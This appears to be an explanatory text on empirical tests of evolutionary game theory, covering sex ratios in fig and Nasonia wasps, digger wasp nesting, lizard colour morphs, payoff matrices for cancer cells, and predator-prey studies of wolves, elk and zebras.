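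The prediction needs a small correction for wasps because their sons develop from unfertilized eggs. Inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons, which favours daughters further. The correction multiplies the predicted share of sons by (1 + F)/(1 + 2F), where F measures inbreeding. *Female biased sex ratios under local mate competition* (1993) explains that F also depends on the number of mothers, n, because a daughter's chance of mating with a brother is 1/n. Where two mothers typically share a place, F is 0.2, and the predicted share of sons falls from 0.25 to 0.21 for two mothers and from 0.375 to 0.32 for four.

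The theory is unusually easy to test because researchers can calculate its prediction from the number of mothers alone and have no payoff to adjust afterwards.

John Werren tested a further prediction in 1980 with *Nasonia vitripennis*, a parasitoid wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. When a second mother lays in a pupa that already contains another's eggs, her best sex ratio depends on how many eggs she adds. If the first mother left 3 sons and 27 daughters, a second mother that adds only 3 eggs should make them all sons, because they will have many females to mate with and few rivals. If she adds 30, she should make only 6 or 7 of them sons. Werren found that second mothers produced a higher proportion of sons when they laid relatively few eggs.

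The model fails another test in the same species. It predicts that a mother that has mated with her brother will lay more daughters than one that has mated with an unrelated male. Shuker (2004) found no such difference, even with five females in a patch, where the predicted effect is larger. The wasps probably cannot tell whether a mate is a relative.

A female fig wasp crawls into a fig and lays one egg in each of many flowers. In many species she dies inside, so researchers can count the mothers. Greeff and Kjellberg collected 36 data sets on 25 species. The share of sons fell in only 2 of 33 data sets when two mothers shared a fig, and in only 1 of 25 when three did. Allen Herre and others also found some evidence that species with more inbreeding lay more daughters, as the theory predicts.

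The exact sex ratios fit Hamilton's predictions less well. Mothers that share a fig typically lay a higher proportion of daughters than predicted. Herre and colleagues remarked that the worst-fitting fig wasp data seemed to be those Hamilton had collected himself.

Part of the mismatch may arise because some offspring die before researchers count them. In one species, about 23 per cent of male larvae died, but fewer than 7 per cent of females did. At those rates, a brood that began with 21 per cent sons would end with about 18 per cent.

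Small errors in the number of sons also have little effect on fitness, although large errors matter. A mother alone in a fig has 80 per cent higher fitness if a tenth of her offspring are sons than if half are, so selection strongly favours a large bias towards daughters. But if two mothers each lay 210 eggs and the best number of sons is 45, a mother with 42 to 48 sons loses at most 0.1 per cent of her fitness. Selection could remove even such small errors in a large, unchanging population, but the best number changes whenever the other mother lays a different clutch.

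### Are the wasps counting their rivals?

The trend in fig wasps has a simpler possible explanation. Females lay mostly sons first and then mostly daughters, and they lay fewer eggs when other females get in their way. Suppose every female lays 10 sons before laying any daughters. If she lays 100 eggs alone, 10 per cent are sons. If two mothers have room for 50 eggs each, the share is 20 per cent, and if four have room for 25 each, it is 40 per cent. The share of sons rises with the number of mothers, even though no female adjusts the number of sons she lays in response to the others.

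Kjellberg and colleagues (2005) therefore called for researchers to reassess whether females "count" other mothers or only their own eggs. *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps* reports experiments on five species in which the researchers killed some females after an hour of laying. Between 66 and 70 per cent of the offspring from that hour were male, compared with 14 to 21 per cent over a female's lifetime. The researchers attributed the trend in all five species to interference between mothers.

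Counting a mother's sons, instead of calculating their share of her offspring, can separate the two explanations. If crowding only cuts the clutch short, a mother should lay no more sons than she would alone, but in five species from three genera she lays more. Researchers also put two or more females into a fig after making all but one unable to produce offspring. In one species they cut off the other females' egg-laying organs, and in another they irradiated the females so that their eggs did not develop. In both species, the female that could still reproduce laid more sons.

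Greeff and Kjellberg conclude that females in about half the species studied respond to other mothers in this way, in addition to the automatic effect of smaller clutches. Laying sons first may also be an adaptation, because it adjusts the sex ratio without requiring a wasp to know how many rivals she has. If so, selection acts on the order in which she lays her eggs and affects the sex ratio only indirectly.

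Steven Orzack also objected that most of these studies compare the prediction with an average. If half the mothers in two-mother figs laid 11 per cent sons and the other half 31 per cent, the average would match the predicted 21 per cent, even though no mother followed the predicted strategy. Fig wasp broods vary more than chance alone would produce. Researchers can now use genetic markers to assign offspring to individual mothers, but no fig wasp study has yet measured how much of the variation is heritable.

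### Digger wasps that take over burrows

Theory supplies the payoffs in the sex-ratio game, but for most behaviour biologists have to measure them in the field. Brockmann, Grafen and Dawkins measured them in *Evolutionarily stable nesting strategy in a digger wasp* (1979), using detailed records of two North American populations of *Sphex ichneumoneus*. Females usually dig and stock their own burrows, but sometimes two occupy the same one. They fight whenever they meet, and only one lays an egg there.

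The researchers tested two explanations for why wasps share burrows. In the first, some wasps start burrows and others join them, and the founders do better when another wasp joins. The data clearly did not fit this model.

In the second, wasps either dig a new burrow or enter an existing one. Diggers often have to abandon burrows that become temporarily unsuitable, and a wasp that enters one of these later saves herself the work of digging. But she cannot tell an abandoned burrow from one still in use, so sharing is an unfortunate by-product of looking for empty burrows.

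Entering yields fewer eggs as it becomes more common, because fewer diggers leave burrows behind and more wasps look for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that digging yields 10 eggs per 1,000 hours. Entering yields 14 when it is very rare, and one fewer for every 10-percentage-point rise in its frequency. The two are equally successful when wasps enter 40 per cent of the time.

The model also predicts how often wasps will share burrows. If wasps enter burrows without regard to whether they are occupied, and 30 per cent of the available burrows are occupied, then about 30 per cent of entries should lead to sharing. This prediction does not depend on how many eggs the wasps lay, so it provides a separate check on the model.

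Brockmann and colleagues reported that the model's quantitative predictions were impressively accurate in one population but failed in the other. They called the successful case one of the only known examples of a mixed evolutionarily stable strategy in nature. They also tried replacing "strategy" with "decision", meaning a moment when an animal commits future time to a course of action. This suits a wasp that can dig one burrow and enter the next, since it is the decisions that must be equally successful.

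The model's failure in the second population is hard to interpret. Conditions there may have changed too recently for the wasps to have adapted, or the model may have left out something important. Without independent evidence of a recent change, the first explanation could be given for any failure.

Even in the first population, the evidence came from watching the wasps, so it did not include the fifth step. An experiment could block abandoned burrows or add artificial ones. If selection or experience holds the two decisions in balance, blocking burrows should make entering less successful and, eventually, less common.

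### Lizards and the phenotypic gambit

Male side-blotched lizards come in three types. Orange-throated males are aggressive and can dominate blue-throated males, but they hold territories too large to guard fully. Yellow-throated males sneak into others' territories to mate, and they do well in those of orange males. Blue-throated males protect their mates from yellow males.

Sinervo and Lively (1996), in *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*, estimated the payoffs to three types of male from field data. They found that each type, when rare, could invade a population of one other type, but that the third type could invade a population of the first. Their model predicted that each type would become common in turn, and the frequencies oscillated in the field over six years.

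This comes closer to testing invasion than checking for equal payoffs would, because the researchers asked how each type does when it is rare. But they inferred the answer from natural variation rather than by introducing rare males into a population. Six years also covers only about one cycle, and climate may affect the frequencies too.

To predict changes in frequency from payoffs, Sinervo and Lively had to make an assumption about inheritance. They assumed that a genetic variant determined each colour, although they had no way to check this in the 1990s (The New York Times, 2026).

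In 1984 Alan Grafen coined the term "phenotypic gambit" for proceeding as if each strategy had its own version of a single gene, its payoff were the number of offspring that inherit it, and mutation had given every strategy a chance to invade. These assumptions are often false, so a biologist who makes them is betting that the errors won't matter much. Hammerstein and Selten's streetcar theory gives some reason to accept the bet for traits that have had a long time to evolve.

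For the lizards, the assumption held only partly. In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) compared the genomes of 44 orange and 45 blue males. They found that the genetic difference between the colours lay in a region next to a single gene, which helps to make both an orange pigment and several chemicals that affect behaviour. This region has two versions, O and B. All 44 orange males had two copies of O, and 42 of the blue males had at least one copy of B. The other three blue males may have had their colour recorded incorrectly.

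Corl and colleagues found no third version for yellow. Of 20 yellow males, 16 had at least one copy of B, and they estimate that about 91 per cent of yellow males in the population carry one. They propose that a male with a copy of B becomes blue if he can hold a territory and yellow if he cannot. In earlier fieldwork, some yellow males turned blue late in the breeding season, typically when a territory became free.

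The new model predicts that blue and yellow males will become common in the same years, because they share their genes. A model with three versions of the gene predicts that each type will tend to decline when another increases. In 14 years of surveys, the frequencies of blue and yellow males rose and fell together, and both types were rarer when orange males were common.

Corl and colleagues simulated both systems of inheritance using payoffs estimated in the field. Over 1,000 generations in populations of 100 lizards, the three-version model lost at least one version in 91 per cent of runs, compared with 3 per cent for the two-version model with 40 per cent of B males turning yellow. The rock-paper-scissors payoffs can therefore maintain variety far better than the original genetic assumption implied.

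Cycles are a weaker test of the new model. One variant produced six-generation cycles, much closer to the five-year cycles in the field than the three-version model's 44-generation cycles. But other variants settle down without cycling, and for the six-generation variant the researchers assumed that 30 per cent more males turned blue than would have been best.

The discovery also changes what counts as evidence. If blue and yellow were separate inherited strategies in a steady mixture, their average payoffs would have to be equal. Under the new model, yellow males can do worse than blue ones indefinitely, because a male without a territory does better by sneaking than by not mating at all. Finding that yellow males had fewer offspring would therefore not refute the model. To test it, a biologist would need to compare males without territories who sneak with similar males who do something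 else.

### Measuring a payoff matrix between cancer cells

The second step is much easier with cells in a dish, because researchers can mix types in any proportion and measure how fast each grows. In 2019 Artem Kaznatcheev and colleagues did this with two lines of lung cancer cells, one sensitive to the drug alectinib and one resistant to it. They grew the cells with and without the drug, and with and without fibroblasts, connective-tissue cells that often surround tumours.

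*Which evolutionary game-theoretic model best captures NSCLC dynamics?* (Garjani, Dubbeldam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in four environments. Each environment had eight starting mixtures, from all resistant to all sensitive cells, with six copies of each. The two cell lines carried different fluorescent proteins, so the researchers could track both by their brightness, which they recorded every four hours for five days.

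If growth rates change linearly with the proportions of the two types, a matrix of four numbers describes the game. *The 2019 mathematical oncology roadmap* reports that the growth of resistant cells changed linearly as the share of sensitive cells rose. The following table shows how to read such a matrix, using invented growth rates in per cent per hour.

| | Among sensitive cells | Among resistant cells |
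|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive cell** | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| **Resistant cell** | 3.0 | 2.8 |

If a share q of the cells is sensitive, sensitive cells grow at 3.4 − 0.8q and resistant cells at 2.8 + 0.2q. These rates are equal when q is 0.6. Each type grows faster than the other when it is rare, so the replicator equation predicts a stable mixture with 60 per cent sensitive cells. If a drug lowers the sensitive cells' growth rate by 1, resistant cells grow faster in every mixture and eventually take over.

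With fibroblasts and no drug, the payoffs that Kaznatcheev and colleagues measured predicted coexistence. In the other three environments, including the one with neither drug nor fibroblasts, the payoffs predicted that resistant cells would win. *The Contribution of Evolutionary Game Theory to Understanding and Treating Cancer* (Wölfl and colleagues, 2022) explains that the environment switched the cells between a "Leader" game and a "Deadlock" game.

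Growing each type on its own would not have been enough, because neighbours can hide or reverse a difference in growth rate, as Barker-Clarke, Gray and colleagues (2025) show in *The balance between intrinsic and ecological fitness reveals hidden regimes*. Suppose a mutant grows 10 per cent faster than ordinary cells when each type is alone. If ordinary neighbours slow it down by that amount, and it speeds them up by the same amount, the two types grow equally fast in every mixture. In payoff matrices from eight published experiments on microbes and cancer cells, Barker-Clarke and colleagues found that such interactions dominated in some cases and the cells' own growth rates in others.

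The 2019 experiment measured payoffs more directly than the studies of wasps and lizards did. However, the researchers only projected the final mixture, using the replicator equation and payoffs measured over five days of growth.

Garjani and colleagues analysed the same measurements with a model that tracks the numbers of cells as well as their proportions. Like the replicator equation, their model predicted that sensitive and resistant cells would coexist when fibroblasts were present without the drug, and that resistant cells would take over whenever the drug was present. With neither drug nor fibroblasts, it predicted that a few sensitive cells would persist, whereas the replicator equation had predicted that they would die out. Garjani and colleagues also found that resistant cells did well because the dish could support more of them. Kaznatcheev and colleagues had thought it was because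 resistant cells grew faster from the start.

The two analyses use the same data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Even the effect of fibroblasts is uncertain in the newer model. It depends largely on how strongly resistant cells suppress sensitive ones. The typical strength of this suppression was lower with fibroblasts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Running the cultures for longer, with fresh nutrients, and starting them with proportions of resistant cells above and below the predicted one would test the equilibrium itself.

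Other researchers have begun to use the method. *A novel combination therapy for ER+ breast cancer suppresses drug resistance* applies it to breast cancer cells in three-dimensional cultures, which resemble a tumour more closely than flat cultures do. The cells' positions may also matter. Wölfl and colleagues describe a simulation of prostate cancer in which the cells reached the equilibrium of the simple game only if every cell could interact with every other at any distance.

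Competition in a dish may also differ from competition in a body. Doctors using adaptive therapy pause a drug when a tumour shrinks, so that the remaining sensitive cells can hold back the resistant ones. In a prostate cancer trial that used a Lotka-Volterra model of competing cells, adaptive therapy nearly tripled the typical time before the disease progressed. Pressley, Cunningham and colleagues (*Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer*, 2026) expected a similar benefit in mice with lung tumours treated with alectinib. The mice survived for an average of 52 days without treatment, 127 days with adaptive therapy and 221 days with continuous treatment.

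The likely reason is that the tumour cells were barely competing. In four of the five untreated mice, tumour growth fit an exponential model, in which cells do not limit one another, better than a model in which growth slows with crowding. Sensitive cells cannot suppress resistant ones if they leave them ample room to grow. Pressley and colleagues did not measure a payoff matrix in the mice, so their trial does not refute the matrix measured in the dish. But it means that researchers should measure competition in the body before they base a treatment on it.

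### Several equilibria and the dispute over adaptation

A model with more than one equilibrium is harder to refute. In the Hawk-Dove game with ownership, "owners win" and "intruders win" are both stable conventions, so observing either one fits the model. The model still rules out some outcomes, such as a population that ignores ownership when everyone can see it. Models with several equilibria can also predict how the outcome depends on the starting point. In the earlier stag hunt, the tipping point was two-thirds stag hunters. If researchers could start two microbe cultures with payoffs like those in the stag hunt, one on each side of that point, the cultures should end up in opposite states.

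In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin raised a more general objection to explaining traits by their benefits, a practice they called the adaptationist programme. They accused biologists of dividing organisms into separate traits, assuming that selection had optimized each one, and inventing another story about its benefits whenever the first one failed. They compared such traits to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces between the arches below a dome. Spandrels are a by-product of putting a dome on rounded arches, although the mosaics fit them so well that the spaces might seem to be the purpose of the design.

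Fig wasps illustrate why this objection is reasonable. The share of sons rises when more mothers lay eggs in the same fig, and for decades biologists took this as evidence that mothers respond to their rivals. In some species, the trend may instead be a spandrel, a side effect of mothers laying male eggs first and running out of room for female ones. Both explanations predict the same trend, so observing it is not enough to distinguish between them.

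Geoff Parker and Maynard Smith replied to such criticism in 1990. They argued that biologists using these models assume that selection has favoured the best available strategy, and do not test whether organisms are optimal. Biologists use that assumption to test more specific ideas about which strategies are available, what the payoffs are and what limits an organism faces. If a prediction fails, at least one of those ideas is wrong.

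The reply is sound as a description of method, but it is also a concession that the method never tests the general assumption of adaptation. A biologist could keep revising the strategies and payoffs until the model fitted, which is what Gould and Lewontin complained about. Testing each revision on new data guards against this. For example, Brockmann and colleagues studied two populations of digger wasps, and their model fitted only one. If they had studied only that population, the model would have looked much better supported than it is.

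Gould and Lewontin's alternatives also need testing. Interference between mothers explains why the share of sons rises in crowded figs, but it does not explain why a fertile female lays more sons alongside females that cannot reproduce. The game model is still useful when a side effect is found. Because it predicted 21 per cent sons for two mothers, rather than just a higher share than for one, biologists could see that the wasps were laying more daughters than predicted and had a reason to study how the wasps lay their eggs.

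## Do wild predators and prey behave as the models predict?

Researchers can rarely control how many wolves an elk meets, whereas they can mix cancer cells in a dish in any proportion. *"Ecology of fear" in ungulates* (Chitwood, Baruzzi and Lashley, 2022) reviewed 275 studies of how hoofed mammals respond to predators, and only three involved deliberately changing the danger. Forty per cent of the studies involved wolves, and 60 of them took place in and around Yellowstone National Park. Much of what biologists know about these games in the wild therefore comes from one predator in one region.

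### What is harder to measure in the wild

Most models pair one predator with one prey species, but wild prey often face several predators that hunt in different ways. Chitwood and colleagues describe a South African study of seven hoofed species and five carnivores. Smaller prey such as impala kept away from areas used by any of the carnivores, while larger prey such as blue wildebeest avoided only the areas that lions and leopards used heavily. According to *Large carnivore dangerousness affects the reactive spatial response of prey*, zebras were twice as likely to flee after coming close to a lion as after coming close to a hyaena.

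Payoffs are even harder to measure. To calculate an equilibrium for elk and wolves, a biologist would need to know how much reproduction an elk loses by leaving good pasture and how much it risks by staying. Researchers disagree about whether wolves' presence reduces elk reproduction at all. *Underestimating the frequency, strength and cost of antipredator responses* (Creel, Winnie and Christianson, 2013) cites falls of 24 to 43 per cent in pregnancy rates in some elk populations after wolves returned to their range. But *Diel predator activity drives a dynamic landscape of fear* (Kohl, Stahler and colleagues, 2018) reports a pregnancy rate of 89 per cent among 15 elk from northern Yellowstone, most of them in good condition.

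The third difficulty is that researchers don't know exactly where the animals are. To save battery, a GPS collar records a position, or "fix", only at intervals, and biologists usually count an encounter when a predator and a prey animal have fixes close together at about the same time. Suppose a wolf affects elk within 1 km and walks 4 km in a straight line between fixes. On each stretch it passes within 1 km of 8 square kilometres of ground, but a circle with a 1 km radius around one fix covers only about 3. Biologists would miss the wolf's encounters with elk in the other 5.

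Predators also wander from the straight line, and uncollared pack members may be some distance from the collared one. Creel and colleagues estimated that with fixes three hours apart, these effects together could make researchers underestimate prey responses more than tenfold. They based part of that estimate on the movements of African wild dogs, so the figure for wolves may differ.

Missed encounters also bias the comparison. Suppose elk spend 30 per cent of their time looking around when wolves are near and 10 per cent when they are not. If wolves were near during a quarter of the observations recorded as safe, the safe average would be 15 per cent, and the measured effect of wolves would shrink from 20 percentage points to 15. The gaps between fixes can be much longer than three hours. In *Dynamic Risk From Mexican Wolves and Mountain Lions Influences Elk Foraging Behavior*, some were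 up to 13 hours, so the researchers used the closest wolf position from the previous 24 hours.

### What a two-sided game would look like in tracking data

In the two-patch game, predators favour the patch with more of the prey's food, and prey are spread more evenly than their food. A map of where both species spend their time can show this pattern, but to tell whether either is responding to the other, researchers also need to know which moved first.

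| | After predators arrive | After prey leave | Time spent close together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither responds** | prey stay | predators stay | about what chance would produce |
| **Only prey respond** | prey leave | predators stay | less than chance |
| **Only predators respond** | prey stay | predators follow | more than chance |
| **Both respond** | prey leave | predators follow | less, more or the same |

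In the last row, the prey's avoidance and the predators' pursuit can cancel out. At the equilibrium of the two-patch game, for example, a prey animal shares a patch with the predator half the time, just as it would if it ignored the predator and chose a patch at random. Researchers who looked only for avoidance would find none, even though both species were playing their best responses.

### Elk and wolves in Yellowstone

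After biologists reintroduced wolves to Yellowstone between 1995 and 1997, the elk there became the original example of the "landscape of fear", a map of how dangerous each place seems to an animal.

Cusack, Kohl and colleagues (2019), in *Weak spatiotemporal response of prey to predation risk*, found little sign of such a landscape. They analysed 69 winter tracks of adult female elk from 2012 to 2016. For each track, they generated 1,000 random ones with similar steps and turns, in the same area and range of elevation. They then tested whether the elk avoided danger more than random movement would. They measured danger by where wolves spent their time, where wolves had killed elk, and how open the vegetation was.

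Only 2 of the 69 elk had winter ranges with less open ground than expected, and none avoided the areas that wolves used most or those where wolves had made the most kills. In a typical hour, about 10 per cent of the elk used open ground less than expected, rising to 15 per cent around midday.

Cusack and colleagues also counted 453 encounters during six 32-day periods, defining an encounter as an elk and a collared wolf being within 1 km of each other in the same hour. Elk that met wolves did so about once every nine days, and no elk met them significantly less often than its random tracks did.

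This last result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers tested each elk separately and corrected for the number of tests, so an elk counted as avoiding wolves only if no more than about 2 or 3 in 1,000 random tracks met wolves as rarely as it did. The 453 encounters came from 120 elk tracks, an average of fewer than four each. If random tracks averaged four independent encounters, about 18 in 1,000 would have none, so even an elk that avoided wolves completely would not have counted as avoiding them. A test that pooled all the elk would have been more sensitive.

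Kohl and colleagues pooled data from 27 female elk tracked in the winters of 2001 to 2004 and analysed 10,199 movements, each about five hours long. Elk avoided open grassland and places with many kills in the morning and evening, when most wolves were active, but favoured those places when wolves were less active. Of the movements that ended where kills were more likely than average, 10.5 per cent ended in the two hours from 4 a.m. and 5.5 per cent in the two hours from noon. An even spread would put 8.3 per cent in each two-hour period. If the analysis had ignored the time of day, elk would have appeared to have little fear of dangerous places.

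The wolves' schedule came from 21 wolves tracked between 2004 and 2013, mostly after the elk study ended. This is probably not a serious problem, because the schedule closely matched the times of 502 encounters that observers saw between 1995 and 2003. A greater concern is that some of the pattern could arise without wolves if elk routinely graze at night and rest by day, since they graze in the open and rest among trees.

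The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, and five researchers worked on both. Yellowstone's northern range had 70 to 98 wolves during the earlier study and 34 to 50 during the later one, so elk may have had less reason to be careful in the later study. The earlier study also mapped danger in squares 30 metres wide, while the later one used 1 km squares, which could miss an elk's move from a meadow into nearby trees. The later study still found a weak version of the same daytime avoidance. Both studies tested only the elk's strategy, not the wolves'.

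### Zebras that leave after meeting lions

Researchers can follow prey after an encounter with a predator instead of asking whether they avoid danger in general. For *Reactive responses of zebras to lion encounters shape their predator-prey space game*, Courbin, Loveridge and colleagues (2016) tracked 22 female zebras from different herds and 21 lions in Hwange National Park, Zimbabwe, between 2009 and 2013. They identified 192 occasions when a zebra and a lion were less than 500 metres apart at night, and compared the zebra's behaviour over the next 48 hours with its behaviour after nights without a lion nearby.

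Most encounters took place within a kilometre of an artificial waterhole. Zebras were more likely to flee within two hours if they were in bushy areas, where lions are harder to see. Those that stayed at first also left by the end of the night. The zebras moved 4 to 5 km, to places far from water where they seldom met lions. Those that had fled early came back towards the waterholes the next day, while those that had left later stayed away for another 24 hours.

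This is much stronger evidence of a response than either Yellowstone study provides, because each zebra serves as its own comparison. It also suggests why other studies find so little. On average, a zebra had one recorded night-time encounter every 35 days and responded for less than 36 hours, so the response took up only about 4 per cent of its time and would almost disappear in a seasonal average.

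Detecting a brief response also takes a lot of data. In *No Evidence of Reactive Avoidance of Baboons*, camera traps in South Africa recorded fewer zebras than expected in the 24 hours after a lion passed. When the researchers cut the zebra records to 500, to match the number they had for baboons, they could no longer detect the effect. They may therefore have found no avoidance in the baboons only because they had too few records.

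Lions in Hwange stay near waterholes all year because prey gather there. When zebras leave, the lions temporarily have fewer prey within reach. Courbin and colleagues followed the zebras but not the lions after each encounter, so their study does not show whether lions respond by following the herd, moving to another waterhole or waiting.

### Wolves that follow migrating prey

Shawler, Barker and colleagues (2025), in *Wolves Use Diverse Tactics to Track Partially Migratory Prey*, studied the predator's behavior. Biologists had long thought that elk could escape wolves by migrating in spring, when young pups keep a pack close to its den. The team collared 99 elk and 19 wolves east of Yellowstone and tracked them from 2019 to 2021. Some of these elk migrate as far as 188 km, others move a short distance, and some stay put all year.

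An earlier version of the study, in Shawler (2024), *Ecological and social dimensions of wolf-livestock conflict in the Greater Yellowstone Ecosystem*, gives results for five packs. Two followed the elk that migrated long distances, and three stayed near elk that migrated a short distance or not at all. The winter and summer ranges of one migrating pack overlapped by 0.27 in 2019 and by 0 in the next two years, on a scale from 0 (separate) to 1 (identical). The overlap for two of the resident packs was 0.67 and 0.75.

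The migrating packs took their pups with them. One moved its month-old pups more than 13 km every May, and the other once moved its pups nearly 24 km. Shawler told WyoFile, a Wyoming news site, that moving pups is risky because wolves from other packs kill them. A pack that moves its pups anyway presumably gains a lot by staying close to the elk.

This is good evidence of pursuit, but not of a two-sided game. Elk migrate to find food as well as to escape predators, and the study did not test whether they changed their routes or timing because wolves followed them. The wolves may also have used cues such as melting snow to predict where elk would be.

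Following the migrating elk could be the best response for one pack and staying the best response for another, so the differences between packs do not show that some were making a mistake. The resident packs had elk nearby all year, and had lost many members to hunting and to culls after attacks on livestock, so they may have known the migration routes less well. Counting the pups that survive in each kind of pack would help to test whether each was making its best response.

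Wolves elsewhere also vary in how far they travel. Michelot and colleagues (2023) tracked 59 wolves and 431 caribou in Quebec over ten years. They classed 36 per cent of the wolves as long-distance migrants, which travelled more than 700 km, and 17 per cent as sedentary. In *Spatial overlap of gray wolves and ungulate prey changes seasonally* (2024), wolves that hunted deer and moose did not follow migrating prey, probably because they had territories to defend.

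*Complex tactics in a dynamic large herbivore–carnivore spatiotemporal game*, a ten-year study of wolves and bison in Prince Albert National Park, Canada, reports that wolves concentrated on patches with the best vegetation for bison, as the two-patch game predicts. The bison kept using those patches, although in at least one season they adjusted their movements to the danger in more complicated ways. A bison is large enough to injure a wolf, so avoiding wolves may not be worth giving up good food.

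### A game with human players

Researchers could avoid many of these measurement problems if they knew where every predator and prey animal was. Dulude-de Broin, Bolduc and colleagues (2025) made this possible in *Impersonating predators and prey to study trophic interactions through real-life simulations* by having people play both roles outdoors. Bolduc and Dulude-de Broin describe in *We impersonated predators and prey to study trophic interactions* how the idea grew out of a summer school in Quebec with 40 participants. Prey had to collect tokens from patches scattered over a natural landscape and could hide in refuges. Predators could run, but prey could only walk. Some players were mid-ranking predators that had to watch out for larger ones.

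The study recorded more than 25 players at once in nine simulations. Predators and prey weighed rewards against risks when they moved. Predators travelled faster along linear landscape features, which made those places dangerous for prey. The rate at which prey collected tokens depended on risk. It also levelled off or changed with the supply of tokens, rather than rising in proportion to it.

The game could be most useful for checking methods. Phones recorded the players' movements, and the researchers also had records of captures and of what each player collected. They could delete most of the positions, as if the players had worn collars with long gaps between fixes, and see whether the usual statistics still detected pursuit and avoidance. They could also change the value of a token or the penalty for capture, which field biologists can almost never do with wolves, and see whether players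 moved as a model predicts.

The game provides little evidence of how animals behave. Its players understood the rules, wanted to win and could plan ahead. The organisers set the speeds and the rewards, and the players did not risk their lives. People balanced food tokens against capture, which makes it plausible that a simple game can produce realistic movements, but elk might make the same movements for different reasons, or might not make them at all.

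### Why the field results are weak or mixed

**Prey may respond only when a predator is near.** The behavior of zebras in Hwange supports this explanation well. So does *Zebra Risk Perception in a Landscape of Fear*, a study in Tanzania, where zebras were not markedly more watchful in areas that lions used heavily than elsewhere. Waiting until danger is close makes sense if encounters are rare and prey usually notice the predator in time. The Yellowstone data on encounters are too sparse to show whether elk do the same.

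**Danger may depend more on terrain and time than on where predators are.** In Yellowstone, wolf packs drive one another away from the best hunting grounds, so elk are not always most likely to die where there are most wolves. Kohl and colleagues found that a model based on wolf density predicted elk movements less reliably than models based on kills or open ground. This can explain why prey seem to ignore predators, but not why Cusack and colleagues also found so little avoidance of open ground and kill sites. *Behavioral effects of wolf presence on moose habitat selection* found no clear avoidance of wolves by Scandinavian moose, but it relied on droppings, which do not show what time of day a moose was there, so it could not detect changes over the day.

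**Hunger may matter more than predators.** Cusack and colleagues thought that the need for winter food best explained why elk kept the same ranges. Models in which animals close to starvation accept more danger also predict this. Researchers could test the explanation more easily by comparing well-fed and hungry elk under the same danger, since food and danger often vary together.

People may matter more than either predators or prey. Kasper, Say-Sallaz and colleagues (2025), in *Wolves and their prey all fear the human "super predator"*, hid speakers in a Polish forest and played recordings of people talking, dogs barking or birds calling. Wolves ran from human voices 2.4 times as often as from bird calls (101 trials), and deer and wild boar ran 3.4 times as often (225 trials). Both the wolves and their prey were active mainly at night, when few people were about.

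Two species that avoid people will tend to be active at the same hours, so wolves could appear to follow their prey in tracking data even if neither was responding to the other. The recordings are strong evidence that the animals fear people, but weaker evidence that this fear makes them nocturnal, because the experiment did not remove people from the forest. Kasper and colleagues point to Chernobyl, where there are hardly any people and wolves are less nocturnal.

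**The equilibrium model may be wrong**, but weak avoidance is not enough to show this. Even in the two-patch game, prey should ignore the predator if the extra food in the richer patch outweighs the danger, and elk may be in a similar position. In a 2019 University of Stirling press release, *New study informs debate on predator-prey relationships*, Cusack noted that elk are much larger than wolves and generally survive encounters with them.

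Cusack and colleagues offered another explanation consistent with equilibrium. Snow and habit keep elk in the same areas each winter, so wolves can stay close to them, while the elk gain by moving unpredictably. Biologists call this a shell game, after the trick in which a player must guess which shell hides a pea. Almost any lack of pattern in the elk's movements would fit this explanation. To support it, researchers would need to show that wolves do worse when elk are less predictable, or that wolves move towards elk after the elk have moved. Without that evidence, or an estimate of what an elk loses by staying near wolves, researchers cannot tell whether elk in Yellowstone respond weakly because they ignore wolves or because staying put is their best response.
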